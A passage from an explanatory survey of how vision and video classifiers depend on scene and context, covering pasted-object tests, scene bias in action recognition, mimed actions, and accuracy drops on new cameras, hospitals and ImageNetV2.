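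The main results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised the scores of four open models by only 3.8 points on average, but Alzahrani and colleagues did not report its effect on the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Companies have since released stronger models than these, so the 49.5% reflects the performance of a broad group of 2026 models and is weak evidence of how well the best of them perform with reasoning switched on.

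### Could editing artefacts explain the results?

An object pasted into a picture may have hard edges, the wrong lighting or an impossible size, and a network might misclassify the picture because of these flaws rather than the change of context. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison between pasted pictures and original photographs, including the one that showed a 23.8-point drop for CLIP.

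Comparing pasted pictures only with other pasted pictures removes much of the problem. Fatima and colleagues pasted the same rectangle in both of their conditions, and the random background still lowered scores by 19 to 30 points. However, their rectangles include a strip of the original surroundings, and the edge of that strip will stand out more in a different scene.

Bersch and colleagues checked whether artefacts become worse with distance. They measured 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and the shape of the outline, and found almost no relationship with distance (the strongest correlation was 0.027). When they adjusted for size, position and how difficult each scene and cut-out was, the average fall shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9, so roughly a third of it probably came from difficult cut-outs appearing more often at long distances. In a separate sample, adjusting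 for how sharply the object's edge stood out changed the slope by less than 1%.

Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that these controls cannot fully separate the effect of an unlikely setting from the effect of mismatched lighting. A polar bear photographed in snow light looks wrong in a kitchen both because polar bears do not belong there and because the light on the bear does not match the light in the room.

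Two studies used unedited photographs, which avoids any effects of the editing itself. Madras and Zemel trained a classifier for each of 171 kinds of object and material in COCO. For nearly all of them, the average penalty for prediction errors was higher on photographs that showed the object or material without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without it. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted 36,335 objects by how well they suited the scene. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least suitable fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most suitable fifth. The same pattern was stronger in their edited pictures.

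Natural photographs avoid damage from editing, but many other things change along with the context. A picture of an aeroplane's cabin, for example, lacks the wings as well as the sky. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it very likely that context has an effect of its own. The size of that effect is less certain, and the larger figures from edited pictures may well be partly due to damage from the editing.

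The image generator can also introduce errors into the altered animals and logos, because it too tends to draw the familiar version. When asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 generated counting pictures passed checks for clarity and correctness. The paper also ran ordinary pictures through the same generator without changing the answer, so that both sets would share the generator's style. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise generated both pictures of every pair with one model, and people answered 97.5% of the altered ones correctly. Vo and colleagues may have the best control, because they drew their flags and game boards with ordinary code instead of an image generator. The models still averaged only 9.25% on the flags and 2.26% on the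 boards.

### When context is good evidence

A second objection is that networks do use context but this is not a fault, because context often points to the correct answer. When Achara and colleagues sorted the COCO photographs of cats and dogs by setting, 71% of the cats were clearly indoors and 5% outdoors, while 5% of the dogs were indoors and 88% outdoors. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, someone who saw only the setting could name the animal correctly in about 94% of the photographs where the setting was clear. A program that ignored the setting would lose this information, which might be the best available when the animal is small or blurred.

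Bersch and colleagues placed objects on black, white or randomly patterned backgrounds to measure how much accuracy networks lose without context. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points. Some of the drop may have occurred because the pictures were unfamiliar, since few training photographs show a dog on a plain black background. But the three backgrounds gave similar results, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of any one of them caused the drop.

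People rely on context too. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter and colleagues, 2021) used a 3D simulator to build household scenes in which objects floated, appeared in unusual surroundings or were the wrong size. People recognised the objects less reliably than in normal scenes. Time pressure also affects how well people do on altered pictures. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, people scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits, well above the models.

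By the theory of cue choice, a network should rely more on context when the object is hard to make out and very little when it is in plain view. A drop in accuracy on strange backgrounds is therefore not enough to show that a network is at fault. Networks partly meet the theory's standard, as ResNet-50 depended on the background more for small objects than for large ones. But a random background still lowered its accuracy by 19 points when the object took up a quarter of the picture.

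The altered pictures are a stricter test because the right answer is plainly visible. Alzahrani and colleagues showed each picture to 25 people for a few seconds and used the majority answer. This hides individual mistakes, but not enough to explain the gap between 97.5% for people and 49.5% for models, so the models give the context too much weight in these pictures. It is less clear whether models also overweight context for the pasted objects in ImageNet-OOC1k, because Bersch and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures. People glancing at them might also lose some of the 9 to 19 points that networks lost.

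## Experiments that separate actions from scenes in video

A video classifier can use the appearance of single frames, the motion between them, and the soundtrack. Often the scene in one frame is enough to identify the action, such as a pool in a swimming clip.

Researchers have tested how much classifiers rely on the scene by hiding the people in clips, freezing or shuffling the frames, moving actors onto other backgrounds and collecting clips of people miming. Most of these designs date from 2018 to 2022, when the standard systems were networks that chose from a fixed list of actions. Researchers have since repeated several of them on vision-language models that answer questions about a clip. Nearly all the experiments leave out sound, so a system that also analysed gunshots and engine noise might make different mistakes.

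### What a scene detector can get right

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, measured how much of a video dataset a classifier can label from still appearance. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place in photographs and trained one extra layer to name actions from its features. If this classifier's accuracy on a dataset is $M$ and random guessing would score $M_{\text{rnd}}$, the dataset's scene bias is

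$$B=\ln\frac{M}{M_{\text{rnd}}}$$

*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports a scene bias of 4.09 on UCF101, a collection of 101 kinds of action. This means that scene features gave 59.7% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. The frames still showed the people, so the features may have included information about their posture as well as the place.

The logarithm makes it hard to compare datasets, and the measure can go higher when there are more categories. *RESOUND* ranks Kinetics as the most biased of eight datasets. Features from a network trained on objects give a bias of 4.33 on UCF101 and 4.51 on Kinetics, a much larger collection with 400 actions. In terms of accuracy, though, object features alone identify about 76% of UCF101 clips and only 23% of Kinetics clips, so UCF101 is easier to solve without motion.

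The same researchers built a dataset, Diving48, in which the scenery gives almost no clue to the action. It contains 18,404 clips of 48 competitive dives, all with much the same board, pool and spectators. A type of network that reaches 85.1% accuracy on UCF101 from three frames scored 16.8% on Diving48. Another network, C3D, which analyses short stretches of video as a block, did better when it saw more of the movement, improving from 11.5% with 8 frames to about 21% with 32.

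Choi and colleagues also tested whether a network trained only to name actions had learned about scenes. A second classifier using the network's features correctly named the type of place in 29.7% of clips, compared with 0.3% by chance. The network had therefore learned a good deal about places, but this test alone does not show that it used that information to choose action labels.

### Hiding the people

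Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, painted a grey box over every person they could detect in Kinetics, and in a second version greyed out everything except the people. They trained and tested the same kind of network on each version:

| Training clips | Tested on original clips | Tested with people hidden | Tested with surroundings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
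| People hidden | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Surroundings hidden | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

A network trained on video with almost no visible people still labelled 65.7% of ordinary clips correctly. Hiding the people during training raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points for a few actions, such as long jump and driving a tractor.

The people alone and the surroundings alone are about equally informative, and having both adds only about ten points. A network can therefore do well in ordinary training by learning either one. However, the separation is imperfect, because the boxes around people include some of the surroundings, such as the snow around a skier, and a moving grey box still shows where the person was and how they moved.

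### Freezing and shuffling the frames

A simple way to remove motion is to repeat one frame for the whole clip. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tested C3D on such clips in *What Makes a Video a Video*. Its accuracy on short clips fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. But C3D had learned from moving clips, so its accuracy could have fallen partly because frozen clips were unfamiliar.

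Two corrections reduced the loss to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics. A second network turned the single frame into a full clip that produced more normal activity inside C3D, and a selection rule chose the frame for which C3D's label had the highest confidence. Accuracy changed by less than one point for about 40% of the actions in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics. Push-ups and juggling were among the actions that most needed real motion, while playing paintball needed it least among the Kinetics actions.

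The second network had learned from videos how things usually move, so it could supply typical motion. The result therefore shows that C3D needed little information about the actual movement in each clip. It does not measure how well a better network could use that movement.

Shuffling a video's frames changes only their order. In *Temporal Reasoning in Videos using Convolutional Gated Recurrent Units* (Dwibedi, Tompson and Sermanet, 2018), order seemed inessential on Kinetics and UCF101 but mattered more on Something-Something, a dataset of small manipulations of objects. *Only Time Can Tell* (2021) identified actions that depend on order by showing people shuffled clips and checking which actions they could no longer recognise.

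Vision-language models often do well on shuffled video too. In *What Happens When* (2025), two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, one about ten times the size of the other, kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. The models may ignore order, or the questions may not require it. *WeaveTime* (2026) helps distinguish these explanations by comparing a model with people. Shuffling barely hurt the model and improved its score on several tasks, but people's accuracy collapsed on questions about time and actions, and recovered when they could see the time of each frame. This suggests that order helped people answer those questions, while the model made little use of it.

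Other recent results are less extreme. In *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests models with questions about brief events, shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for a Qwen model, 5.2 for a Gemma model and 2.4 for an Intern model. The models answered only 18% to 27% of the questions correctly before shuffling, so the Qwen model lost 29% of its correct answers and the Intern model 13%. Removing the frames that showed the key event lowered all three models' accuracy more than shuffling did.

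Training can make models rely more on the order of frames. *ORDO* (2026) reports that shuffling or reversing the frames lowered ordinary models' accuracy on a motion test by about 9 points. After training on examples whose answers depend on order, the drop was 24 to 30 points. But a higher score alone does not show that a model relies more on order. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), reward-based training raised one model's accuracy on ordered frames from 37.1% to 41.9%. The model still did slightly better on shuffled frames than on ordered ones, and its accuracy with no frames rose by more, from 17.1% to 27.6%, so much of the gain probably came from better guessing.

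A model that ignores the order of frames may still use the person's posture instead of relying on the scene, because a single frame can show a swimmer's arms as well as the pool. To separate their effects, experimenters have to change the person or the place without changing the other.

### Actors on other backgrounds

In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) cut people out of clips frame by frame and put them in front of still images (photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes). The accuracy of a network called TSM fell from 71.1% to 37.4% on Kinetics and from 94.6% to 25.6% on UCF101, where one might expect a larger drop because the dataset has high scene bias.

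People could still recognise the action in 85% of the altered Kinetics clips and 96% of those from UCF101, so the editing had not destroyed the actions. But people had an easier task than the networks. Three people saw each clip with the name of an action and said whether the moving parts showed it, whereas TSM had to choose among 400 labels on Kinetics. The gap between people and networks is therefore smaller than these percentages suggest.

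Li and colleagues then froze each altered clip on a single frame, so it lacked both the original scene and any motion. TSM still classified 17.2% of the Kinetics clips correctly. Li and colleagues attribute this to cues such as clothing and equipment, since someone can wear a swimsuit without swimming or hold a bow without shooting it. They count all of this accuracy as bias, but a still frame also shows posture, which is arguably part of the action.

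Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the editing itself, as with edited photographs. On ARAS, a collection of real videos of actions in unusual scenes, TSM scored 57.9%, a much smaller drop. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different clips, but it suggests that 37.4% may overstate the effect of an unusual setting.

The main recent test of this kind, *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025), placed people performing one action against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The models chose among the person's action, the background's action and three random actions, so guessing would pick each label 20% of the time. The last column shows the models' accuracy on mimed clips, also with five options.

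| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action | Right on mimed clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

Every model chose the action associated with the background more often than the one the person was performing. CLIP and SigLIP2, a similar model, received only the middle frame, which put them at a disadvantage. The two InternVL3 models answered questions about several frames. Giving InternVL3 more frames increased its correct answers and reduced its background errors.

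Making InternVL3 larger helped in a different way. The 78B model was 5 points more accurate than the 8B model, and nearly all the improvement came from choosing the three random labels less often. Its background errors hardly changed, so it was about as likely to be misled by the scene. Stronger models have appeared since, and this result may not hold for them.

The effect also depends heavily on the background. With all 400 labels available, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the clips with a weather studio behind the actor. It never predicted the background's label when the background came from clips of ballet or clarinet playing, activities that can take place in many settings.

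### Mimed actions

Mimes remove the usual objects and places without any editing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 clips of 50 mimed actions, such as playing the violin with no violin, and checked that a person could recognise each one. They then tested networks trained on ordinary Kinetics clips:

| Input to the network | Accuracy on mimed clips |
|---|---|
| Colour frames | 8.6% |
| Optical flow (how each part of the picture moves) | 11.8% |
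| Features that describe body pose | 14.2% |

The pose network did best here, even though its accuracy on ordinary Kinetics clips is only 32.8%, against 74.5% for the colour network. Its advantage came from actions with large objects, such as playing the guitar. When the object was small or absent, the colour network did slightly better. In one clip, someone mimed playing the piano on a cloth-covered table. The colour network labelled it a back massage, while the flow network, which has no information about the table's appearance, got it right.

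All three scores are low, and missing context is only part of the reason. Mime artists exaggerate, and the colour network was right about half as often on them as on other people. The networks also had to choose among 400 labels, including several for eating different foods, which made the task harder. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Slow-Only got 6.3% of the mimed clips right with 400 labels and 57.6% with five.

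*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) compared a network that analysed motion with one limited to single frames. On Kinetics, they scored 54.5% and 50.7% respectively. Analysing motion barely helped on mimed clips, where it should have mattered most, and the networks scored 18.9% and 18.4%.

*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 86 mimed actions, recorded with motion capture and rendered with different characters, backgrounds and viewpoints. Both open and commercial vision-language models did significantly worse than people.

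### Actions that are not in the clip

Vision-language models can also describe an action that never happened. In examples from *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), models shown a snowy mountain with nobody on it described a person skiing. An action can also lead models to misidentify the scene. When people boxed in a library, models identified the place as a boxing ring.

In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors systematically, using 11,306 clips. For each of 15 kinds of scene, they found actions that occur there more often than elsewhere, then asked about those actions in clips that did not contain them. Ten open models often failed these questions even when they were good at recognising actions that did occur. The models did worst on clips that stopped just before a predictable ending, so the expected sequence of events misled them more than the scene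 did. When a long jump was cut off before the landing, for example, they tended to report the landing anyway.

Training on more detailed descriptions can increase a model's reliance on the scene. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) observed that models fine-tuned on rich captions wrote longer descriptions that got the setting right but the action wrong. They argue that the scene is easier to link to words because it stays visible throughout a clip, while the decisive movement may be brief. This explanation fits the theory of simple features, but their evidence for it is mostly illustrative examples.

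### When the actor wears the camera

A body-worn camera moves with the wearer's head or chest, so the picture shakes and swings, and objects can leave the frame when the wearer turns. The experiments above treat the actor's body as the core cue, but first-person footage usually shows no more of the wearer's body than the hands. The remaining cues are the hands, whatever they hold, the surroundings and the motion of the camera.

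The pose network of Weinzaepfel and Rogez misclassified every clip of making a cake. They explain that people often film this action from their own viewpoint, where the pose detector fails to find a body. The detector had not been trained on such footage, which resembles Facebook's explanation that it had too few examples like the Christchurch video. So the network that depended least on scenes in the mime test failed when the actor wore the camera.

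Measuring the effect of viewpoint requires first-person and third-person footage of the same activity, which two well-known collections provide. For Charades-Ego, people acted out everyday scripts once in front of a camera and once wearing one. Ego-Exo4D recorded each performance with worn and fixed cameras at the same time, which is the better control because only the viewpoint differs.

*EgoExoBench* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal models on more than 7,300 questions that required linking first-person and third-person video. The models did well on single views but struggled to match people, actions and timing across the two. Evidently, their representations of an event did not carry over easily from one viewpoint to the other. But linking views is harder than labelling one clip, so the results don't show how much accuracy a violence classifier would lose on helmet-camera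 footage.

*EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) used only first-person video, with 8,000 questions designed to trigger false answers about sights and sounds. GPT-4o and Gemini scored only 59%. The trick questions may have lowered the score as much as the viewpoint did. To separate the two effects, a study would need to ask the same questions about third-person footage of the same events.

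### Shootings, paintball and car washes

None of these studies tested Facebook's moderation systems. Some members of Huang's team worked at Facebook, but the team analysed C3D on public datasets. The experiments can only make some explanations of Facebook's errors more plausible than others.

A shooting and a trip through a car wash have no action in common, so a classifier that confused them was probably relying on the scene or the movement of the camera. The evidence that classifiers rely on scenes is strong because it comes from several experimental designs and many networks, but the evidence for camera movement is indirect. Optical flow includes the camera's motion as well as the motion of people and objects, so a network could learn to use it. Li and colleagues used still backgrounds, which removed any camera movement behind the actors and may have caused part of the drop they measured.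 But C3D lost only 5 or 6 points without a clip's real motion, which suggests that appearance mattered more, at least for that network.

C3D could recognise paintball from a single frame, perhaps by the masks, guns and barriers, though a real attack might share some of these. But a paintball player and a gunman aim and fire in much the same way, so telling them apart requires context, such as the paint, the protective masks and the absence of injuries. Writing about mimes, Weinzaepfel and Rogez similarly argue that an ideal system would recognise both the action and whether it is real. For a moderation system, judging whether a shooting is real depends largely on context, so a classifier that used only body movement would probably confuse paintball with shootings more often.

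## Tests on images from new places, cameras and hospitals

The direct way to measure how much accuracy a trained classifier will lose at a new site is to test it on newly collected, labelled images from another time, place or instrument. Because these images are unaltered, pasted edges and impossible lighting cannot distort the results. But the camera, scenery, objects and labellers may all differ between the old and new images, so the test alone cannot identify the cause of a drop in accuracy.

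### A second test set for ImageNet

Engineers had been tuning classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the high scores would hold on new photographs collected as similarly as possible. To build the new test set, ImageNetV2, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, kept to a similar upload period, and had crowd workers check the labels under nearly the original instructions.

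The best classifier on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and most of the others lost 11 to 14 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers scored lower on the new photographs because those photographs were slightly harder. The drop was too large to be chance, which moves a score by about one point either way with 10,000 pictures. Overfitting to the old test photographs was a more plausible cause, but it should have made recent classifiers, which had been through the most tuning, gain less on the new photographs than on the old. They gained slightly more, with each extra point on the old test matched by about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed.

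Small changes in how the pictures were chosen made the test harder. Workers saw grids of 48 candidate pictures and picked those that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who pick a picture, its selection frequency, roughly measures how obvious the object is. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates. On the set that matched the selection frequencies of the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on the set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the set of the most frequently picked pictures.

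The matched version is puzzling because its average selection frequency (0.73) was slightly higher than the original's (0.71). Engstrom and colleagues (2020) offered a statistical explanation: ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how obvious a picture is, so if the new pool contains more unclear pictures than the old one, some of them will be selected even when the estimates match. After correcting for this, they put the unexplained part of the drop at about 3.6 points. This makes ImageNetV2 weak evidence that fresh photographs from the same source cause a large loss, but much better evidence that a classifier's accuracy depends on how clear its test pictures are. People seem less sensitive to the difference. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well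 on both sets.

### Familiar objects at odd angles

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) was designed to avoid the biases in how people usually photograph objects. Contributors photographed real objects with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The pictures were unedited but the scenes were staged, so the dataset falls between an experiment and a natural test. Classifiers' performance was 40% to 45% lower on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks.

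*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, drew boxes around the objects and found that networks did about 20% to 30% better on the isolated object than on the whole scene. The surroundings evidently caused many of the errors, though not necessarily because they were unusual. ObjectNet's scenes are more cluttered than ImageNet's, and naming a lamp that sits beside a hammer is a different mistake from calling the hammer a lamp because of the room it is in.

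Some of the drop in accuracy has nothing to do with context. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points to objects that people also find extremely hard to recognise, and to a helmet that looks little like other helmets. Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for doubtful labels. It is still unclear how much of the drop comes from the viewing angle, how much from the background, and how much from objects that are simply hard to recognise.

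### Wildlife cameras at new sites

A camera trap takes a picture when something warm or moving passes. It stays in one place, so its background changes little, and no photographer chooses the framing. This makes camera traps convenient for testing how a classifier performs when only the site changes.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal, taken by 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. Alternating the days kept changes of season out of the comparison.

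| Input | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the images removed most of the scenery and halved the gap between known and new cameras, from 22 points to 11. This is consistent with the idea that the classifier had learned the ten backgrounds it was trained on. But cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large picture, and it reduced errors at the known cameras too. Even with cropping, the error rate at the new cameras was more than double the rate at the known ones. Lighting, viewing angle and the type of flash could all contribute to the remaining gap. The mix of species probably does not, because it was similar overall in the two groups of cameras.

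The paper also includes real photographs of cows on a beach. Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were all correct but did not include "cow". They were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", each with a confidence of 0.97 or higher.

All 20 cameras stood in one region with the same wildlife. Moving to another region is harder. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) warn that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" there, partly because the backgrounds are new and partly because some species are missing from the training data. *WildIng* (2026) tests classifiers across continents, using the Southwest photographs and others from the Serengeti.

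Even with more than 200 cameras in the training set, the standard networks of 2020 identified animals less accurately at new cameras than at known ones. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, measured this in a wildlife task with 182 species, using macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of the animals it finds. Macro F1 is the average over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common deer. The score was 47.0 at known cameras and 31.0 at new ones.

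*WILDS* includes only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance, and it lists others that were left out because the shift did not. Its results therefore show how large the drop from a realistic shift can be, but averaging them would overstate the usual drop.

### Tissue slides, chest X-rays and eye scans

In Camelyon17, the pathology task in *WILDS*, a classifier has to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, and half contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Standard networks reached 93.2% on slides from the hospitals they had trained on and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible, and earlier work suggests that hospitals' slides differ mainly in the dye.

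The evidence of what went wrong is better for chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital, to train networks to detect pneumonia. They used X-rays from Indiana University only for testing. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from institutions they had not been trained on. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

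About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Someone who knew nothing about lungs could therefore get an AUC of 0.861 by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Networks could recognise the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia detector's AUC of 0.931 was therefore much less impressive than it looked, although this doesn't prove that the detector worked by recognising the hospital.

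DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested systems that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so anything that identified the source also predicted the label. The detectors were almost perfect on new X-rays from the same sources but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that the detectors relied on text markers near the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders, as well as on the lungs.

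Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, did about as well as specialists in the laboratory. It then failed in Thai clinics in a way that accuracy scores would not have shown. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 clinics. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the clinic had no properly darkened room. Patients whose images were rejected were asked to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes even when a nurse could read the image easily. These referrals resulted from a practice that many researchers would recommend, which is declining to label unfamiliar images.

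Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of slides, and add a small classifier on top. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises two studies that tested whether these features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. In the first, de Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models and could predict the hospital from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of them.

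A network can contain information about the hospital without using it, just as a video classifier can contain unused information about the scene. But de Jong and colleagues also traced classification errors to similarities between slides from the same hospital, which suggests that the hospital information does affect the network's predictions.

In the second study, Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models with a robustness index, which measures whether the pieces of tissue that a model represents as most similar share their biology or their hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the test data, which cover 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Correcting the colours of the slides and then the features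 did not eliminate the loss between hospitals.

Pathology models still had trouble with data from new hospitals in mid-2026. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, start from the observation that a classifier trained at one hospital often does worse at another, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) calls these models fragile on unfamiliar data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the robustness index can hide a vulnerable group of patients because it gives only one number for a whole collection. The paper's own measure, which scores each sample, ranked 20 models in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, so some models are consistently better than others at separating biology from hospital effects.

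### When the old score predicts the new one

The ranking of classifiers barely changed between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how general this is, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the old data against its accuracy on the new data. On many shifts the points fell close to a line of the form

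$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + v$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch up.

The published ImageNetV2 scores are an example of a close fit. A line through the best classifier and AlexNet has $u = 0.94$ and $v = -0.31$. The line predicts 66.7% for a deep version of ResNet, which scored 67.0%, and 62.0% for the network VGG-19, which scored 61.9%. It predicts 25.3% for a method that predates deep networks, which scored 24.1%.

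Miller and colleagues report the fit as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for:

| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) to a new version of the test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife at new cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
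| Wildlife at new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

When two distributions differ a lot, the Ben-David bound allows the new accuracy to lie anywhere in a wide range, so it doesn't predict anything like this.

Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that produces such a line. Give every picture a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and every classifier a skill $s$. Suppose the classifier gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the pictures gives

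$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is thus a straight-line function of skill on each test set. Eliminating $s$ from the two equations leaves a straight line between the two accuracies, with

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}$$

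If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier slides down by the same amount on this scale.

Recht and colleagues offered this model only as an illustration, but it suggests when classifiers' accuracies on old and new images should stop falling on a line. The model assumes a single scale of difficulty that holds for every classifier. Suppose one classifier relies on the colour of the dye and another on the shape of the cells. Images from a new hospital that uses a different dye would be hard for the first and easy for the second, so no single scale would hold for both, and the linear relation should fail.

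On Camelyon17, accuracy at the known hospitals does not reliably predict accuracy at the new one. Among models with 95% accuracy at the known hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and artificially varying the training images only reduced it. Miller and colleagues also consider another explanation, which is compatible with the first. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set is effectively much smaller than it looks. In a simulation, such repetition increased the spread.

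They also prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. Accuracies lie close to a line when the shift moves the categories in a direction unrelated to anything the classifiers have learned. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relationship can become highly irregular. Simple noise can also weaken the relationship. Adding random speckle to the CIFAR-10 pictures gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, while speckle with the same statistical pattern as the pictures gave 0.93.

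The classifier with the best ordinary test score is therefore usually a sensible choice for a buyer who expects a shift like the one in ImageNetV2, but that score may be nearly useless for choosing between two good classifiers for a new hospital.

### Effective robustness

A line also makes it possible to ask whether a classifier handles a shift better than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. Taori and colleagues give the example of two classifiers. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new data, but the first lost far less. To separate the two qualities, they fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary classifiers and define the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ as its height above that curve:

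$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

In a 2020 study of 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on or near the curve that predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet from accuracy on ImageNet. Robustness to artificial damage such as blur and noise was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, training on 300 million extra images narrowed the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same images had an effective robustness slightly below zero, meaning it was slightly less accurate than the curve predicted.

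Mixing random guesses into a classifier's answers can raise its effective robustness while making it less accurate on both the original and the new data, because the accuracy of random guessing doesn't fall when the data change. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a technique raises a model's accuracy on the new data compared with the same model without it.

### Why CLIP lost less

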